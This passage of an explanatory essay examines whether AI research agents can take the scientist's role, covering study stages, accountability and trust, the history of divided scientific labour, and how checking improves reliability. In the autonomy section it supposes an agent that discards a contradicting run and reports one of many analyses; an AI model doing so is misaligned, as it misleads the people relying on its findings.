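# AI research agents in the role of scientist: how science divides its work, and who answers when one system does all of it

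## What the role of scientist consists of

An AI research agent is a system built on AI models that carries out several stages of a research project with little or no human direction between them. Given a topic, such a system can propose a hypothesis, test it experimentally, analyse the data and write a paper. Most work entirely in software, though some direct laboratory robots. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) traces the ambition to build such systems back to Adam, a robot that formed and tested hypotheses about yeast genes in the 2000s.

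People have usually divided the work of research, and those named on a publication answer for it. Whether a machine can take over the scientist's role depends on what the role includes. Part of it is a set of tasks, which a system may perform well or badly. The rest is a relationship with other people, who believe the scientist, give her credit, question her and can penalise her.

### The four stages of a study

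Suppose a team wants to know whether a compound from a plant slows the growth of a common bacterium. Their study has four stages: generating a hypothesis, running experiments, analyzing the results and communicating the findings.

The team starts by predicting that the compound will lengthen the bacterial population's doubling time, because earlier work showed that a chemically similar molecule blocks an enzyme the bacterium needs. The earlier work may be wrong, or another group may have already settled the question. More subtly, researchers sometimes notice a pattern in their data and then present it as the hypothesis they set out to test, even though data that suggested an idea cannot also serve as an independent test of it. *A manifesto for reproducible science* (Munafò, Nosek and colleagues, 2017) lists this practice, called HARKing (hypothesising after the results are known), among the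 threats to reproducible research.

The team then runs the experiment, growing the bacterium in a plate of small wells. Half of the wells receive the compound dissolved in alcohol and half receive alcohol alone, because alcohol by itself can slow growth. An instrument measures the cloudiness of each well every ten minutes, since a denser culture lets less light through. But a deeply coloured compound also absorbs light and can make a sparse culture look dense. The team may also forget the alcohol-only wells, or use too few wells to detect a modest effect. A study's power is its chance of detecting a real effect of a given size. Munafò and colleagues report that studies of statistical power have persistently found it to be below 50%, across decades and disciplines, which means a team would miss a real effect of that size more often than it would find it.

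The instrument produces a couple of thousand readings, which the team has to turn into an answer. They decide how to calculate a growth rate, which wells to discard as contaminated and what to compare. Comparing the final density of the cultures would be simple but might miss the slowdown, since a slowed culture can still catch up overnight. King describes this kind of failure as an analysis that is mathematically correct but answers the wrong question.

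Freedom of choice in the analysis also produces false positives. By convention, many researchers call a result significant if chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than 5% of the time. Suppose the compound does nothing and the team examines ten outcomes, such as the doubling time, the delay before growth starts and the final density. If the outcomes were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would be about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Reporting only the outcome that "worked" is outcome switching, and a team can do it without meaning to deceive anyone. Munafò and colleagues cite an extreme case from brain imaging, in which researchers analyzed one dataset in almost 7,000 ways and over 90% of locations in the brain showed significant activation in at least one analysis. They add that rapid, flexible and automated analysis makes it easier to read meaning into noise.

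Finally the team writes a paper, a journal sends it to reviewers, and other laboratories build on it if it is published. Reviewers mostly see what the team shows them. If the team ran the plate three times and describes only the run in which the compound slowed growth, the paper will mislead even if every sentence in it is accurate. The same problem affects whole fields, because studies with positive and novel results are more likely to be published than studies that found nothing, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Authors can also claim too much, for example by calling a compound an antibiotic when they have only shown that it slows a bacterium in a plate.

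Real projects return to earlier stages. *From AI for Science to Agentic Science* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes research by AI systems in almost the same four stages, except that the last one covers validating a finding and using it to refine the next hypothesis. In either version, a mistake in one stage affects the later ones. If the compound's colour spoils the readings, a competent analysis and a careful write-up will not correct them.

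### Tasks and standing

Scientists often describe their job by its tasks. In Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research*, Julian Togelius, a computer scientist at New York University, says the new systems make him uneasy because "this is what I do," giving generating hypotheses and reading the literature as examples. In the same article, David Leslie, an ethicist at the Alan Turing Institute in London, distinguishes the shared practice of science from what happens in a computational system, which implies that a list of tasks leaves something out.

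Much of what the list leaves out is standing, meaning how other people treat someone as a scientist, which is separate from the steps of the study. Once the bacterium paper appears, another laboratory may believe it and order the compound without repeating the test. The authors get credit, which helps them win jobs and grants. A reader who doubts the growth curves can write to them for the raw readings and expect a reply. If it turns out that they invented the readings, their university can dismiss them.

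Tasks and standing can also belong to different people. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) draws a related distinction between an activity, the actor who performs it and the authority to accept its results. A student may run the plates while a professor decides whether the results are good enough to publish. Standing is broader than this authority because it also covers what happens to people after the decision.

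A retraction at the California Institute of Technology illustrates all of this. Frances Arnold, a chemical engineer there, shared the 2018 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. In May 2019 she and two colleagues, Cho and Jia, published a paper in *Science* on enzymes that make lactams, building blocks for certain drugs. Other scientists believed it and gave it credit. According to Undark (2020), a review in the same issue praised the study, and *Physics World* pointed to its potential for new antibiotics. Attempts to reproduce the work then failed. Cho, Jia and Arnold explain in their retraction statement that the enzymes did not have the activities and selectivities they had claimed, and that the first author's laboratory notebook lacked entries and raw data for key experiments.

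Arnold announced the retraction in January 2020 and apologised in public. She wrote that she had been busy when the group submitted the paper and "did not do [her] job well." The notebook belonged to someone else, so her failure was one of supervision. She was answerable for the paper because of her position and because her name was on it. Chemistry World's *Frances Arnold's masterful retraction highlights the problems with publication-driven science* reports universal praise for how she handled it, so answering for an error does not always damage a scientist's reputation, though scientists commonly fear that it will.

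Answering for a paper does not require agreeing with its critics. In July 2025 *Science* retracted a 2010 paper claiming that a bacterium used arsenic in place of phosphorus, an element found in all known life. The authors stand by their findings and dispute the decision, according to Retraction Watch's *After 15 years of controversy, Science retracts 'arsenic life' paper* (2025). Fifteen years after publication, particular people were still answering the paper's critics.

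### Accountability, reliance and trust

The most useful definition of accountability comes from the study of government. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify their actions to the forum, which can question the actor and judge the answers. If the judgement is unfavourable, the actor may face consequences. Bovens had European institutions in mind, but science has the same parts. The scientists who wrote the bacterium paper are the actors, and the forum may be a journal, a university, a funder or the readers.

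He argues that consequences must be possible, even if nobody ever imposes them. Without that possibility, an explanation is just information that someone chose to give. He also argues that transparency is not enough for accountability. A team that posts every reading online makes scrutiny easier, but posting the readings does not oblige the team to respond to what others find.

In science, accountability is the duty to explain and correct a result, and to face sanctions if it proves wrong through one's own fault. The requirement of fault protects scientists who make honest errors. If a supplier's mislabelled bottle misled the bacterium team, and no reasonable check would have caught it, the team owes its readers a correction but does not deserve punishment.

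Reliance requires much less than trust. To rely on something is to act on the expectation that it will work, and a person can do that while having doubts. The team relies on its incubator to stay at 37 degrees. If it fails, they will be annoyed, but it will not have wronged them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* makes the same point with an alarm clock, which can disappoint its owner by breaking but cannot betray her.

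Trust is reliance on someone who has an obligation to the person relying, and whom that person can blame for failing. A researcher who asks a colleague to record readings overnight trusts the colleague to record what the instrument showed, and can blame the colleague for going home early and making the numbers up. The philosopher Annette Baier distinguished trust from mere reliance by the fitting reaction to being let down, which is feeling betrayed rather than just disappointed. Philosophers disagree about what must be added to reliance to make it trust, and some leave obligation out.

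Scientists depend every day on work they cannot fully check. A microbiologist, for example, may be unable to judge the chemistry in a paper she co-signs. Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, describes a widely accepted view among philosophers of science that such collaboration needs trust as well as reliance, and that this trust is possible only between agents who can answer for what they do.

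### Three degrees of autonomy

Laboratories have long used software, and a spreadsheet raises no new questions about who the scientist is. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) defines an autonomous research agent as a system that executes at least one stage of research and selects the next action within that stage without a human. By this definition, a person who types every instruction is still using a tool. The definition is wider than the one at the start of this section because it includes systems that handle a single stage.

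The bacterium study could involve AI to three degrees. At the lowest, a researcher uses a tool within one stage, such as a program that fits a growth curve to the readings she has selected. At the next, an agent performs a whole stage. She gives it the readings and a question, and it decides which wells to discard, which statistical test to run and what to try if the first test fails. She then decides what the output means. At the highest, she supplies a topic and a budget. The agent picks the compound, designs the plates, runs them with a robot or in simulation, analyses the data, chooses which results to report and writes the paper.

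Other authors cut the scale elsewhere. *AI in the EGI e-infrastructure* (2026), a paper about a federation of scientific computing providers, has three steps with similar boundaries, which it labels augmented, automated and autonomous AI. Longer scales match only roughly:

| Degree | What people still decide | Ding and colleagues | King | Wei and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool used within one stage | Each step, and what the output means | L0–L1 | 0 | 1 |
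| Agent that performs a stage | The task, the inputs and the use of the result | L2 | 1 | 2 |
| Agent that runs all stages and chooses among its own results | The broad goal, resources and limits | L3–L4 | 4 | 3 |

King's levels 2 and 3 fall between the rows of the table. They cover systems that join several tasks but need repeated human approval, and systems that choose and run experiments within a question that people have fixed. Assigning the levels is also less reliable than a table makes it look. When a second coder independently graded ten systems from the survey by Ding and colleagues, using only abstracts, the two coders agreed on the level of autonomy for only five.

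At the highest degree, the agent's power to choose which results to report matters as much as the number of stages it carries out. The agent might analyse the growth data in twenty ways and report one. If the compound did nothing and the analyses were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would be about 64%. A human team can do the same, but its members are likely to know about the other nineteen analyses. When the agent works alone, those analyses may be recorded only in the execution log, which lists everything the agent did, including what it did not report. Ding and colleagues argue more generally that a system can automate research tasks without automating scientific judgment, by which they mean deciding whether a finding is new, valid and well enough supported.

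They also grade systems on "accountability", by which they mean whether the developers disclose things such as prompts, execution records and human interventions. In Bovens's terms, that is transparency. A reader can learn what happened from a complete log, but the log doesn't establish who has to explain it.

### Two questions in one

Asking whether an AI research agent can be trusted as a scientist means asking both whether its results are reliable enough to act on and whether anyone can answer for them. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (2026) also treats verifying results and taking responsibility for them as separate challenges, and argues that agents make both harder.

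Reliability is how often results hold up when others check them, and how much is enough depends on the use. A laboratory choosing which of a thousand compounds to test next can tolerate many errors, but a hospital setting a dose cannot. A system's degree of autonomy does not show how reliable it is. As King points out, a moderately autonomous system may make an important discovery while a fully autonomous one produces trivial or incorrect work.

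Arnold's paper had people to answer for it, and its results were still wrong. An agent's results could also be reliable with nobody to answer for them. Suppose an agent tests compounds against bacteria, and independent laboratories repeat 200 of its findings and confirm 196. A drug company sensibly relies on the agent, then loses a year's work because of one of the four errors. It finds in the log that the agent discarded a run that contradicted its conclusion, and asks for an explanation. The developer sold the software without a guarantee. The researcher who started the run only typed in a topic and read the abstract, and nobody had given her the job of checking further. The agent can generate an apology, but it has no post or reputation to lose. Its 98% success rate does not help the company find someone who owes it a correction.

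Appointing such a person would not by itself change the success rate either. If a professor agrees to sign every paper the agent produces and take the blame for mistakes, the company has someone to complain to, but the same four findings in 200 are still wrong. The rate improves only if the prospect of blame leads her to check the work and she can find the errors.

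## How scientific work came to be divided among people

Scientists have put their names to other people's work since experimental science began. Robert Boyle, the seventeenth-century chemist, paid assistants to do much of the labour behind books that carried only his name. Research groups have since grown from a few servants to thousands of physicists, and the rules about who signs the work have changed too.

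### Boyle's paid assistants

Boyle was the son of an earl and paid for his laboratory himself. His best-known instrument was an air pump, which removed most of the air from a glass globe so that he could see what happened to a candle, a bird or a barometer inside. Robert Hooke, then his paid assistant, built the version that worked, and Boyle published the experiments in 1660. He named Hooke in the book, but did not name most of the other people who tended his furnaces, prepared his chemicals, worked the pump and wrote down readings.

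Shapin (1989), in *The Invisible Technician*, explains this silence by the assistants' social position. Boyle's readers believed him partly because he was a gentleman and did not depend on an employer for wages. A servant did, so his word counted for less. Even if only an assistant had seen a reading, the report was more credible coming from Boyle. Shapin also notes that assistants tend to appear in Boyle's reports when something has gone wrong, for example when someone has broken a vessel.

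Denis Papin, a French physician and inventor, did more than any of them. He worked for Boyle in the late 1670s, when Boyle was often ill. Papin brought a pump of his own design, performed the experiments, kept the records and drafted much of the text. Boyle set the general line of inquiry and approved what Papin did. He published the results under his own name in 1680, though he explained in the preface how much Papin had contributed. Today Papin would expect to be the first author.

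### Observatories and their computers

Observatories divided the work more finely because they had so much arithmetic to do. An astronomer measuring a star's position noted the time it crossed a thin wire in the eyepiece. Before anyone could use that time, someone had to correct it for errors in the clock, the tilt of the telescope and the bending of starlight by the atmosphere. Astronomers call this reducing an observation. The calculation is much the same for every star, and a large observatory had to repeat it thousands of times a year.

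George Airy, who directed the Royal Observatory at Greenwich from 1835 to 1881, organised its work like a production line. In the later part of his tenure, observers pressed a key when a star crossed a wire in the telescope, and an electrical device marked the moment on paper wrapped around a turning barrel. Clerks known as computers then read the times off the paper and did the calculations. The observers left the interpretation to others, although some also did some computing and some computers trained as observers.

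Most of the computers were adolescent boys. Cambridge University Press' *When Life Interrupts Science* describes how Airy reduced the skill their jobs required, using set formulas and close supervision to limit human error. The public and the Navy took their time from Greenwich, so they had to trust its figures. The boys had low pay and little job security, and the observatory dismissed some for falling ill. They also played pranks on senior staff and wrote to the newspapers about their working conditions. Greenwich published its observations in annual volumes whose title pages said that the work had taken place under Airy's direction, and he answered for calculations that he had designed and others had mostly carried out.

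The Harvard College Observatory hired women for similar work. Henrietta Swan Leavitt joined in 1895, left for some years, and returned in 1903 at 30 cents an hour, according to Linda Hall Library's *Henrietta Swan Leavitt* (2024). Other staff photographed the southern sky from an observatory in Peru and sent the glass plates to Harvard, where Leavitt compared them to find stars whose brightness varied. She found hundreds in the Small Magellanic Cloud, now known to be a separate galaxy.

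Leavitt's job was to measure stars, but she also noticed a pattern. Among stars of one type, the Cepheids, the brighter ones took longer to brighten and fade. Differences in distance would normally hide this relation, because a star can look bright just by being near. But the stars in the Small Magellanic Cloud are all at about the same distance from Earth, so the ones that looked brighter really were brighter. She made a preliminary announcement in 1908 and spent three more years gathering evidence.

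*Periods of 25 Variable Stars in the Small Magellanic Cloud* (Leavitt and Pickering, 1912) gave the relation its definitive form. Edward Pickering issued the circular as the observatory's director and stated at the start that Leavitt had prepared its contents. Its authorship can therefore fairly be described in two ways. A modern catalogue lists both as authors, with Leavitt first, while Linda Hall Library describes the paper as published under Pickering's name, with full credit to Leavitt.

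Other astronomers could use Leavitt's relation without measuring her plates again. Once they knew the distance to one Cepheid, they could calculate the distance to any other from its period and apparent brightness. Harlow Shapley used the relation to estimate the size of the Milky Way, and in 1923 Edwin Hubble used it to show that the Andromeda nebula lies outside our galaxy.

### The laboratory under a principal investigator

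In the nineteenth century, German university chemists such as Justus von Liebig began running laboratories where students did research as part of their training. The arrangement spread, and after the Second World War American funding agencies reinforced it by awarding grants for projects led by a named scientist, the principal investigator. This person raises the money, chooses the broad questions and hires the staff. Doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers do most of the experiments and much of the analysis. They also usually write the first draft of the paper, which the principal investigator then revises.

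Unlike Boyle's servants, students and postdoctoral researchers expect to be authors, because they hope to run their own laboratories and need the credit to do so. In the life sciences, the person who did most of the work is usually listed first and the head of the laboratory last. Technicians who do not plan on a scientific career may still get only a line of thanks at the end of the paper, or no credit at all.

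The discovery of pulsars, stars that emit regular radio pulses, is a well-known case of this division. Antony Hewish, a radio astronomer at Cambridge, designed a telescope to study distant galaxies. Jocelyn Bell, his doctoral student, helped to build it, operated it from 1967 and read its output by eye, nearly a hundred feet of chart paper a day. She noticed a small irregular trace that kept appearing when the telescope observed the same part of the sky. Hewish at first suspected human-made interference, but faster recordings showed pulses about 1.3 seconds apart. The paper appeared in *Nature* in 1968 with five authors, Hewish first and Bell second. In 1974 Hewish shared the Nobel Prize in Physics with Martin Ryle, the head of the group, but Bell was not included.

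Many astronomers thought this unjust. Bell, by then Bell Burnell, defended the decision in an after-dinner speech in 1977. She argued that a supervisor has the final responsibility for whether a project succeeds and takes the blame when a student's project fails, so she thought it fair that he should benefit from a success. She based credit on responsibility for the whole project, while critics of the decision based it on making the discovery, and by that standard she had the strongest claim.

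### Collaborations with thousands of authors

Particle physicists divided their work further than anyone else. The historian Peter Galison describes an early stage of this in *Image and Logic* (1997). Around 1960, Luis Alvarez's group at Berkeley photographed the tracks that particles left in a tank of liquid hydrogen, and took far more photographs than its physicists could study. The group hired scanners, most of them women without physics degrees, to search the photographs for patterns the physicists had specified and to measure the tracks. Computers reconstructed the collisions from these measurements, and physicists interpreted the reconstructions. As at Greenwich, the people who looked at the raw data followed written instructions and did not sign the result.

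Later detectors recorded collisions electronically and were too large for one university to build. At ATLAS, a large experiment at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, separate groups built the parts of the detector over many years. Others calibrate it, write the software and run the computing. A group of perhaps a few dozen people analyses the data for one question, such as how often a certain particle decays into two photons. The hypothesis it tests may come from theorists outside the collaboration. In 1964, Peter Higgs and others proposed the particle now named after him, nearly half a century before anyone detected it.

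The whole collaboration signs the paper, usually in alphabetical order. In 2015 ATLAS and CMS, another large experiment at CERN, published a joint measurement of the Higgs particle's mass with 5,154 authors. The article took up nine pages and the list of authors and institutions another 24. Someone who spent years on the detector's magnets is listed the same way as someone who did the final calculation, because the result depended on both.

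The sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina compared physicists at CERN with molecular biologists in *Epistemic Cultures* (1999). In the biology laboratories, each researcher usually had their own project, and the head represented the laboratory outside it. In the physics experiments, nobody could own a project in this way, because no individual could produce a result without the rest of the collaboration. She concluded that the experiment had in effect replaced the individual as the author of knowledge. This fits the published papers better than it fits careers, because physicists still apply for jobs individually and rely on colleagues to explain in letters what they did.

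### Why teams grew

Particle physics is an extreme case, but teams have grown in almost every field. Across 171 science and engineering subfields in the Web of Science, a large index of journals, the average paper had 1.9 authors in 1955 and 3.5 in 2000. Teams grew in all but one of these subfields. In the social sciences, the share of papers with more than one author rose from 17.5% to 51.5% over the same period. The arts and humanities were the only area where single authors still wrote more than 90% of papers.

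The cost of equipment may explain part of the growth in teamwork, since a detector or a genome sequencer needs many people and is easier to pay for together. But mathematicians need little equipment, and their share of papers with several authors also rose, from 19% to 57%. Cheaper communication probably helped by letting people work together at a distance. A larger number of researchers would also allow finer specialisation, but teamwork grew nearly as fast in fields where that number rose slowly. Changing customs may account for some of the increase, because a laboratory that once thanked an assistant in a footnote may now list her as an author. However, these customs vary widely between fields, and the trend is similar in most of them.

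Teams also came to write the most cited papers. In science and engineering, a team's paper received on average 1.7 times as many citations as a single author's in 1955, and 2.1 times as many in 2000. Teams have more members to cite their own earlier work, but removing self-citations lowers the ratio by only 5 to 10%. In the 1950s the most highly cited papers were still more likely to have a single author. By the end of the century, a team's paper was 6.3 times as likely as a single author's to receive at least 1,000 citations. Citation counts measure how much other researchers used a paper, not whether its results were right.

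In *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009), the economist Benjamin Jones offers an explanation that covers mathematics as well as physics. Before researchers can add to a field, they have to learn what is already known, and that body of knowledge keeps growing. They can study for longer or learn a narrower part of the field, but if they narrow, they need colleagues who know the rest.

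Suppose a project requires knowledge that would take one person 12 years to learn, and people are willing to train for six. Two people can cover it. A generation later, the same kind of project requires 24 years' worth of knowledge, and people train for eight. The project now takes three people, and each knows a third of what it requires instead of half. In practice the team has to be even larger, because its members need some shared knowledge to understand each other.

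Jones tested the idea on American patents. Inventors' age at their first patent rose by a little over half a year per decade, they became less likely to move between technical fields, and the number of inventors per patent increased. In his model, people choosing a career can avoid a field that takes unusually long to learn, so those who enter such a field should specialise more narrowly and work in larger teams, but should not start much later than people elsewhere. The patents fit this prediction too. In *Age and Great Invention* (2010), he found that the age at which Nobel laureates and great inventors did their celebrated work rose by about six years over the twentieth century.

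The argument is persuasive, but the evidence for it is indirect. Nobody can directly measure the stock of knowledge in a field, and a later start may have other causes. Young scientists may spend longer as postdoctoral researchers because permanent jobs are scarce, even if they finished learning what they needed years earlier. That would raise the age at which they first lead a project but would not explain why they specialise more narrowly.

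### Who does which stage today

For most of this history, people could find out who did what only by studying notebooks and letters. Many journals now ask authors to state their contributions. For years the journals of PLOS, an open-access publisher, used five standard categories: conceiving and designing the experiments, performing them, analysing the data, contributing materials or tools, and writing the paper. These match the four stages of a study fairly closely, with the supply of materials added.

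In *Contributorship and division of labor in knowledge production* (2016), Vincent Larivière and colleagues examined 87,002 papers that state what each author contributed. Authors divided the work most in medicine and least in fields such as mathematics, physics and the social sciences. The first and last authors typically took part in more tasks than the people listed between them, who often did just one. Writing was the most common task except in medicine.

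Tasks also varied with seniority. Junior authors were more likely to perform the experiments, and senior authors were more likely to design the study, supply materials and write, as would be expected in a laboratory run by a principal investigator. So a scientist's role changes over a career, from producing the data to deciding which data to collect and what to say about them. Senior scientists may not have used their laboratory's current instruments for years.

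In *Division of labor in collaborative knowledge production* (2020), Carolin Haeussler and Henry Sauermann used more than 12,000 articles from *PLOS ONE* to study how team size affects the division of labor. In larger teams, a larger share of members were specialists who contributed to only one or two activities. The division was sharper for empirical work, such as performing experiments, than for conceiving the study or writing it up.

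Some of this increase is arithmetic. Two authors who split five tasks without overlap must do two and a half each on average, whereas ten authors could do one each and still have two people on every task. The difference between kinds of task is more informative. A team that adds a fifth person to run samples gains almost one more person's output, but a fifth person designing the study has to reach agreement with the other four.

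These statements have weaknesses as evidence. One author usually fills in the form for everybody, and may be generous or may not know who did what. The form gives the same credit for an afternoon's help as for a year's work. Someone credited with writing the paper may have drafted all of it or corrected two sentences, so the high figures for writing probably overstate how many people shaped the text. The forms also cover only authors, so a technician who ran the samples but is not listed as an author is as hard to find in these data as Boyle's assistants are in his books.

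### Who still understood the whole

Throughout these changes, someone had to understand enough of the study to write the paper. Boyle could leave the pump to Papin, but he had to know what the experiments were supposed to show before he could approve the account. A boy at Greenwich could correct star positions all day without knowing their purpose, because Airy knew it. The head of a biology laboratory may be unable to run the newest microscope, but should be able to explain why the images support the conclusion.

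This understanding was never complete. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig discussed a particle physics paper with 99 authors. None of them could have done the experiment alone, even with unlimited time, because it required several kinds of expertise. Hardwig added that some of the authors might not know how the others had arrived at a given number. Some particle physics papers now have more than fifty times as many authors.

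Even in the largest collaborations, the small group that did the analysis drafts the paper, along with a much longer internal note on the methods. Colleagues who did not take part in the analysis review both, and then the whole collaboration can comment before submission. Knorr Cetina emphasises the constant meetings and status reports through which groups at CERN tell each other what they know. Galison describes a similar exchange between theorists, experimenters and instrument builders, who can work together through a limited shared language without learning each other's trades.

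In a collaboration of this kind, the people who write the paper understand its whole argument but take many of its premises from others. A physicist who has measured how often the Higgs particle decays into two photons can explain how her group chose the collisions, how it estimated the number that would look the same by chance, and why the excess is too large to be an accident. She can also outline how she knows that the detector measures photon energies correctly, but she has to send readers to the calibration group for the details.

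## What division does for the reliability of results

Dividing scientific work can make results more or less reliable. A physicist who takes a calibration from another group benefits from their greater knowledge of the detector, but she is also less likely to notice their mistakes. The main benefits of division are that researchers who try different methods are more likely to solve a problem between them than if they all tried the same one, and that researchers who handle different stages of a study can catch one another's errors.

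### Spreading researchers across methods

Suppose four chemists want to find the structure of a molecule and can use either of two methods. If n chemists work on a method, the chance of success is 0.8(1 − 0.5ⁿ) for method A and 0.6(1 − 0.5ⁿ) for method B. These chances approach 0.8 and 0.6 as more chemists join, and each chemist closes half of the remaining gap. The first chemist on method A adds 0.4 to the chance of success, the second 0.2, the third 0.1 and the fourth 0.05.

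| Chemists on A | Chemists on B | A succeeds | B succeeds | At least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| 0 | 4 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.56 |

The last column assumes that the methods succeed or fail independently. Moving the fourth chemist to method B lowers A's chance of success by 0.05. But A fails 30% of the time with three chemists, and B now succeeds in 30% of those cases, which adds 0.09. The community's chance of success therefore rises by 0.04.

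The chemists will miss this improvement if each picks the better method. Method A is better for any given number of people, so all four choose it. Knowing which method the others have chosen does not help if each chemist wants to be in the group that finds the answer. The fourth chemist has a 75% chance of being in that group if she joins the other three, and a 30% chance if she works alone on the other method.

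Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, described this as a conflict between what is rational for each scientist and what is rational for the community. In his story, every chemist chooses X-ray crystallography over building models by guesswork, because it gives an individual better odds. Only model-building could have worked, so they never find the structure. He also calculated when a community should split, for methods that respond to extra staff as in the example. It should do so when

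ln p₁ − ln p₂ < kN

Here p₁ and p₂ are the better and worse methods' chances of success with unlimited staff, N is the number of scientists, and k measures how quickly a method approaches its limit as people join. A split therefore makes sense if there are many scientists, if a method soon has all the people it can use, or if the methods are about equally promising. In his version, Kitcher assumes that the two methods cannot both succeed, which simplifies the algebra, and he says the conclusions are similar without that assumption.

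Continental drift is one of his real cases. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists had apparently rigorous arguments that no available force could move a continent. A few geologists, notably Alexander du Toit, kept developing Alfred Wegener's theory anyway. Given the evidence at the time, du Toit may have been unreasonable to believe the theory. But geology was better off because somebody was working on it, and in the 1960s geologists accepted that continents move.

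### Credit for being first

Ambition can produce a better division of work than disinterested judgement. Kitcher imagines a prize for finding the structure, which everyone who used the successful method is equally likely to win. If all four chemists use method A, each has an 18.8% chance of the prize (0.75 ÷ 4). A chemist who moves to method B would be the only one using it, and it succeeds 30% of the time. If she wins half the time when both methods succeed, her chance of the prize is 19.5%, which is slightly better, so one chemist moves. A second would not follow, because her chance would fall from about 20% to 16%. By acting in their own interest, the chemists end up with three on method A and one on method B, the best division in the table.

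The gain depends on having to share the prize. If everyone who used a successful method received a full prize, nobody would leave method A.

Scientists compete under the priority rule, which gives credit to the first person to make a discovery and little or none to later finders, however hard they worked. In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), Michael Strevens defends the rule as a way to allocate researchers among research programmes so that society benefits as much as possible. Rewarding effort instead would give nobody a reason to leave a crowded method.

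In practice the rule is less strict. According to Kellogg Insight (2025), second-place projects in structural biology are nearly 20% less likely to appear in a top journal, and their papers receive 21% fewer citations. In the example, three and one would still be the stable division even if the slower method kept four fifths of the credit.

The incentive can fail when a method needs several people to have a real chance of success. A lone chemist who switches to it gains almost nothing, so everyone may keep their current method even if a group of ten could succeed with the other one. Kitcher's remedy is a laboratory head who can move a whole group at once.

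All of this concerns the chance of finding an answer. Kitcher assumes that everyone can recognise a right answer once somebody has it, but recognising it is often the hardest part. Romero (2017), in *Novelty versus Replicability*, argues that the case for the priority rule depends on strong assumptions about whether findings can be replicated. He adds that the rule discourages people from trying to replicate them, since only the first discovery earns much credit.

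The credit may also go to the wrong person. Rubin and Schneider (2021), in *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery*, simulated networks of scientists who hear about discoveries through their contacts. In runs where a member of a long-established group and a member of a newer group made the same discovery, the member of the established group won the credit about 42% of the time and the member of the newer group about 17%, with no clear winner in the rest. Scientists who expect this may choose projects for the recognition they can get, which can lead a community away from the best division of work.

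Racing to be first can also make the work worse. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) studied the Protein Data Bank, a public collection of protein structures with objective quality scores. They predicted each project's citations from facts available before it began, then compared projects at the 90th percentile of predicted citations with those at the 10th. The more promising structures were 4 percentage points more likely to be the subject of a race. Researchers finished these structures over two months faster, and the structures' quality was about 0.7 standard deviations lower.

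The link between promise and poor quality was weaker among publicly funded groups that had less need to publish first. This suggests that competition was at least partly responsible, and that the link didn't arise only because the more promising proteins were harder to solve. Later teams recovered most of the lost quality by repeating the experiments. Hill and Stein estimate that such improvements have cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971.

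*Competition for priority harms the reliability of science, but reforms can help* (Tiokhin, Yan and Morgan, 2021) reports a similar problem in a simulation, where rewarding researchers for publishing first led them to use smaller samples. Giving more credit to those who came second reduced the harm.

AI research agents tend to cluster on similar topics, but someone running many of them could assign them to different ones, much like the "philosopher-monarch" whom Kitcher imagines directing all research. That operator would not have to rely on ambition to spread the agents out.

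### Checking between stages

In the team testing a plant compound on a bacterium, the scientist who proposed that the compound slows growth probably hopes it does. If she also decides which wells look contaminated, she may be quick to discard a treated well in which the bacteria grew fast. She could do this without being dishonest, because people tend to look harder for faults in readings they did not expect. An analyst who had no part in proposing the hypothesis has less reason to favour it, and can ask why she discarded those wells and kept others.

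Blind analysis has a similar effect because it hides information from the analyst. A colleague labels the wells with codes. The analyst decides which wells to discard, how to calculate the growth rate and which statistical test to use before learning which wells contained the compound. When she sees the real labels, she reports the result without changing the method.

Physicists often hide the answer from themselves until their analysis is finished. In the 1930s Frank Dunnington measured the ratio of the electron's charge to its mass, and his result depended on an angle in the apparatus. He asked his machinist to make the angle roughly 340 degrees, and measured it exactly only after he had finished the rest of the analysis. Until then he could not tell whether his result was close to the accepted value, so he could not stop looking for errors just because the two agreed.

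Blinding protects the choices that an analyst makes, but it cannot repair readings that the compound's colour has already spoiled.

Separate teams can also work on the same question. For *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (2018), Raphael Silberzahn and colleagues gave 29 teams the same data and asked whether football referees give more red cards to players with dark skin. The teams chose different statistical models and adjusted for different factors. Twenty found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. Someone who read only one analysis would not have known how much the result depended on those choices.

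Teams that collect their own data give more protection against error, particularly if they are rivals. In 1998 two competing groups of astronomers reported that the expansion of the universe is accelerating, because distant exploding stars looked fainter than expected. Each group had good reason to look for mistakes in the other's work. But both used the same type of exploding star to measure distance. If those stars had been dimmer in the distant past, both groups would have been wrong in the same way. Later measurements that did not rely on these stars, including those of the radiation left over from the Big Bang, supported the result.

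### Errors that every checker misses

Suppose three people check a paper and each misses 20% of the errors. If their misses are independent, the chance that all three miss a given error is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%.

Now suppose the three trained in the same laboratory, where they all learned the same faulty assumption. Errors that follow from it make up 10% of all errors, and none of the three ever catches one. This is a shared blind spot, a kind of error that several checkers all miss for the same reason. Each person still misses 20% of errors overall, so half of her misses fall in the blind spot. The other half fall among the remaining 90% of errors, where she misses one in nine. If those other misses are independent, the share that all three miss is

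0.10 + 0.90 × (1/9)³ ≈ 0.101

or about 10.1%. Now 101 of the 1,000 errors get through instead of eight, even though each person is as good at checking as before.

Adding similar checkers barely helps. A fourth lowers the figure to 10.0%, and no number of them can lower it further. If the fourth instead comes from somewhere else and misses half of all errors, whatever their kind, the figure falls to about 5.1%, even though she is much worse at checking than the others.

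Real checkers will rarely be completely independent or share a blind spot this neatly. The overlap between their misses is also hard to measure, because nobody can count the errors that everyone missed.

### Specialised teams and retractions

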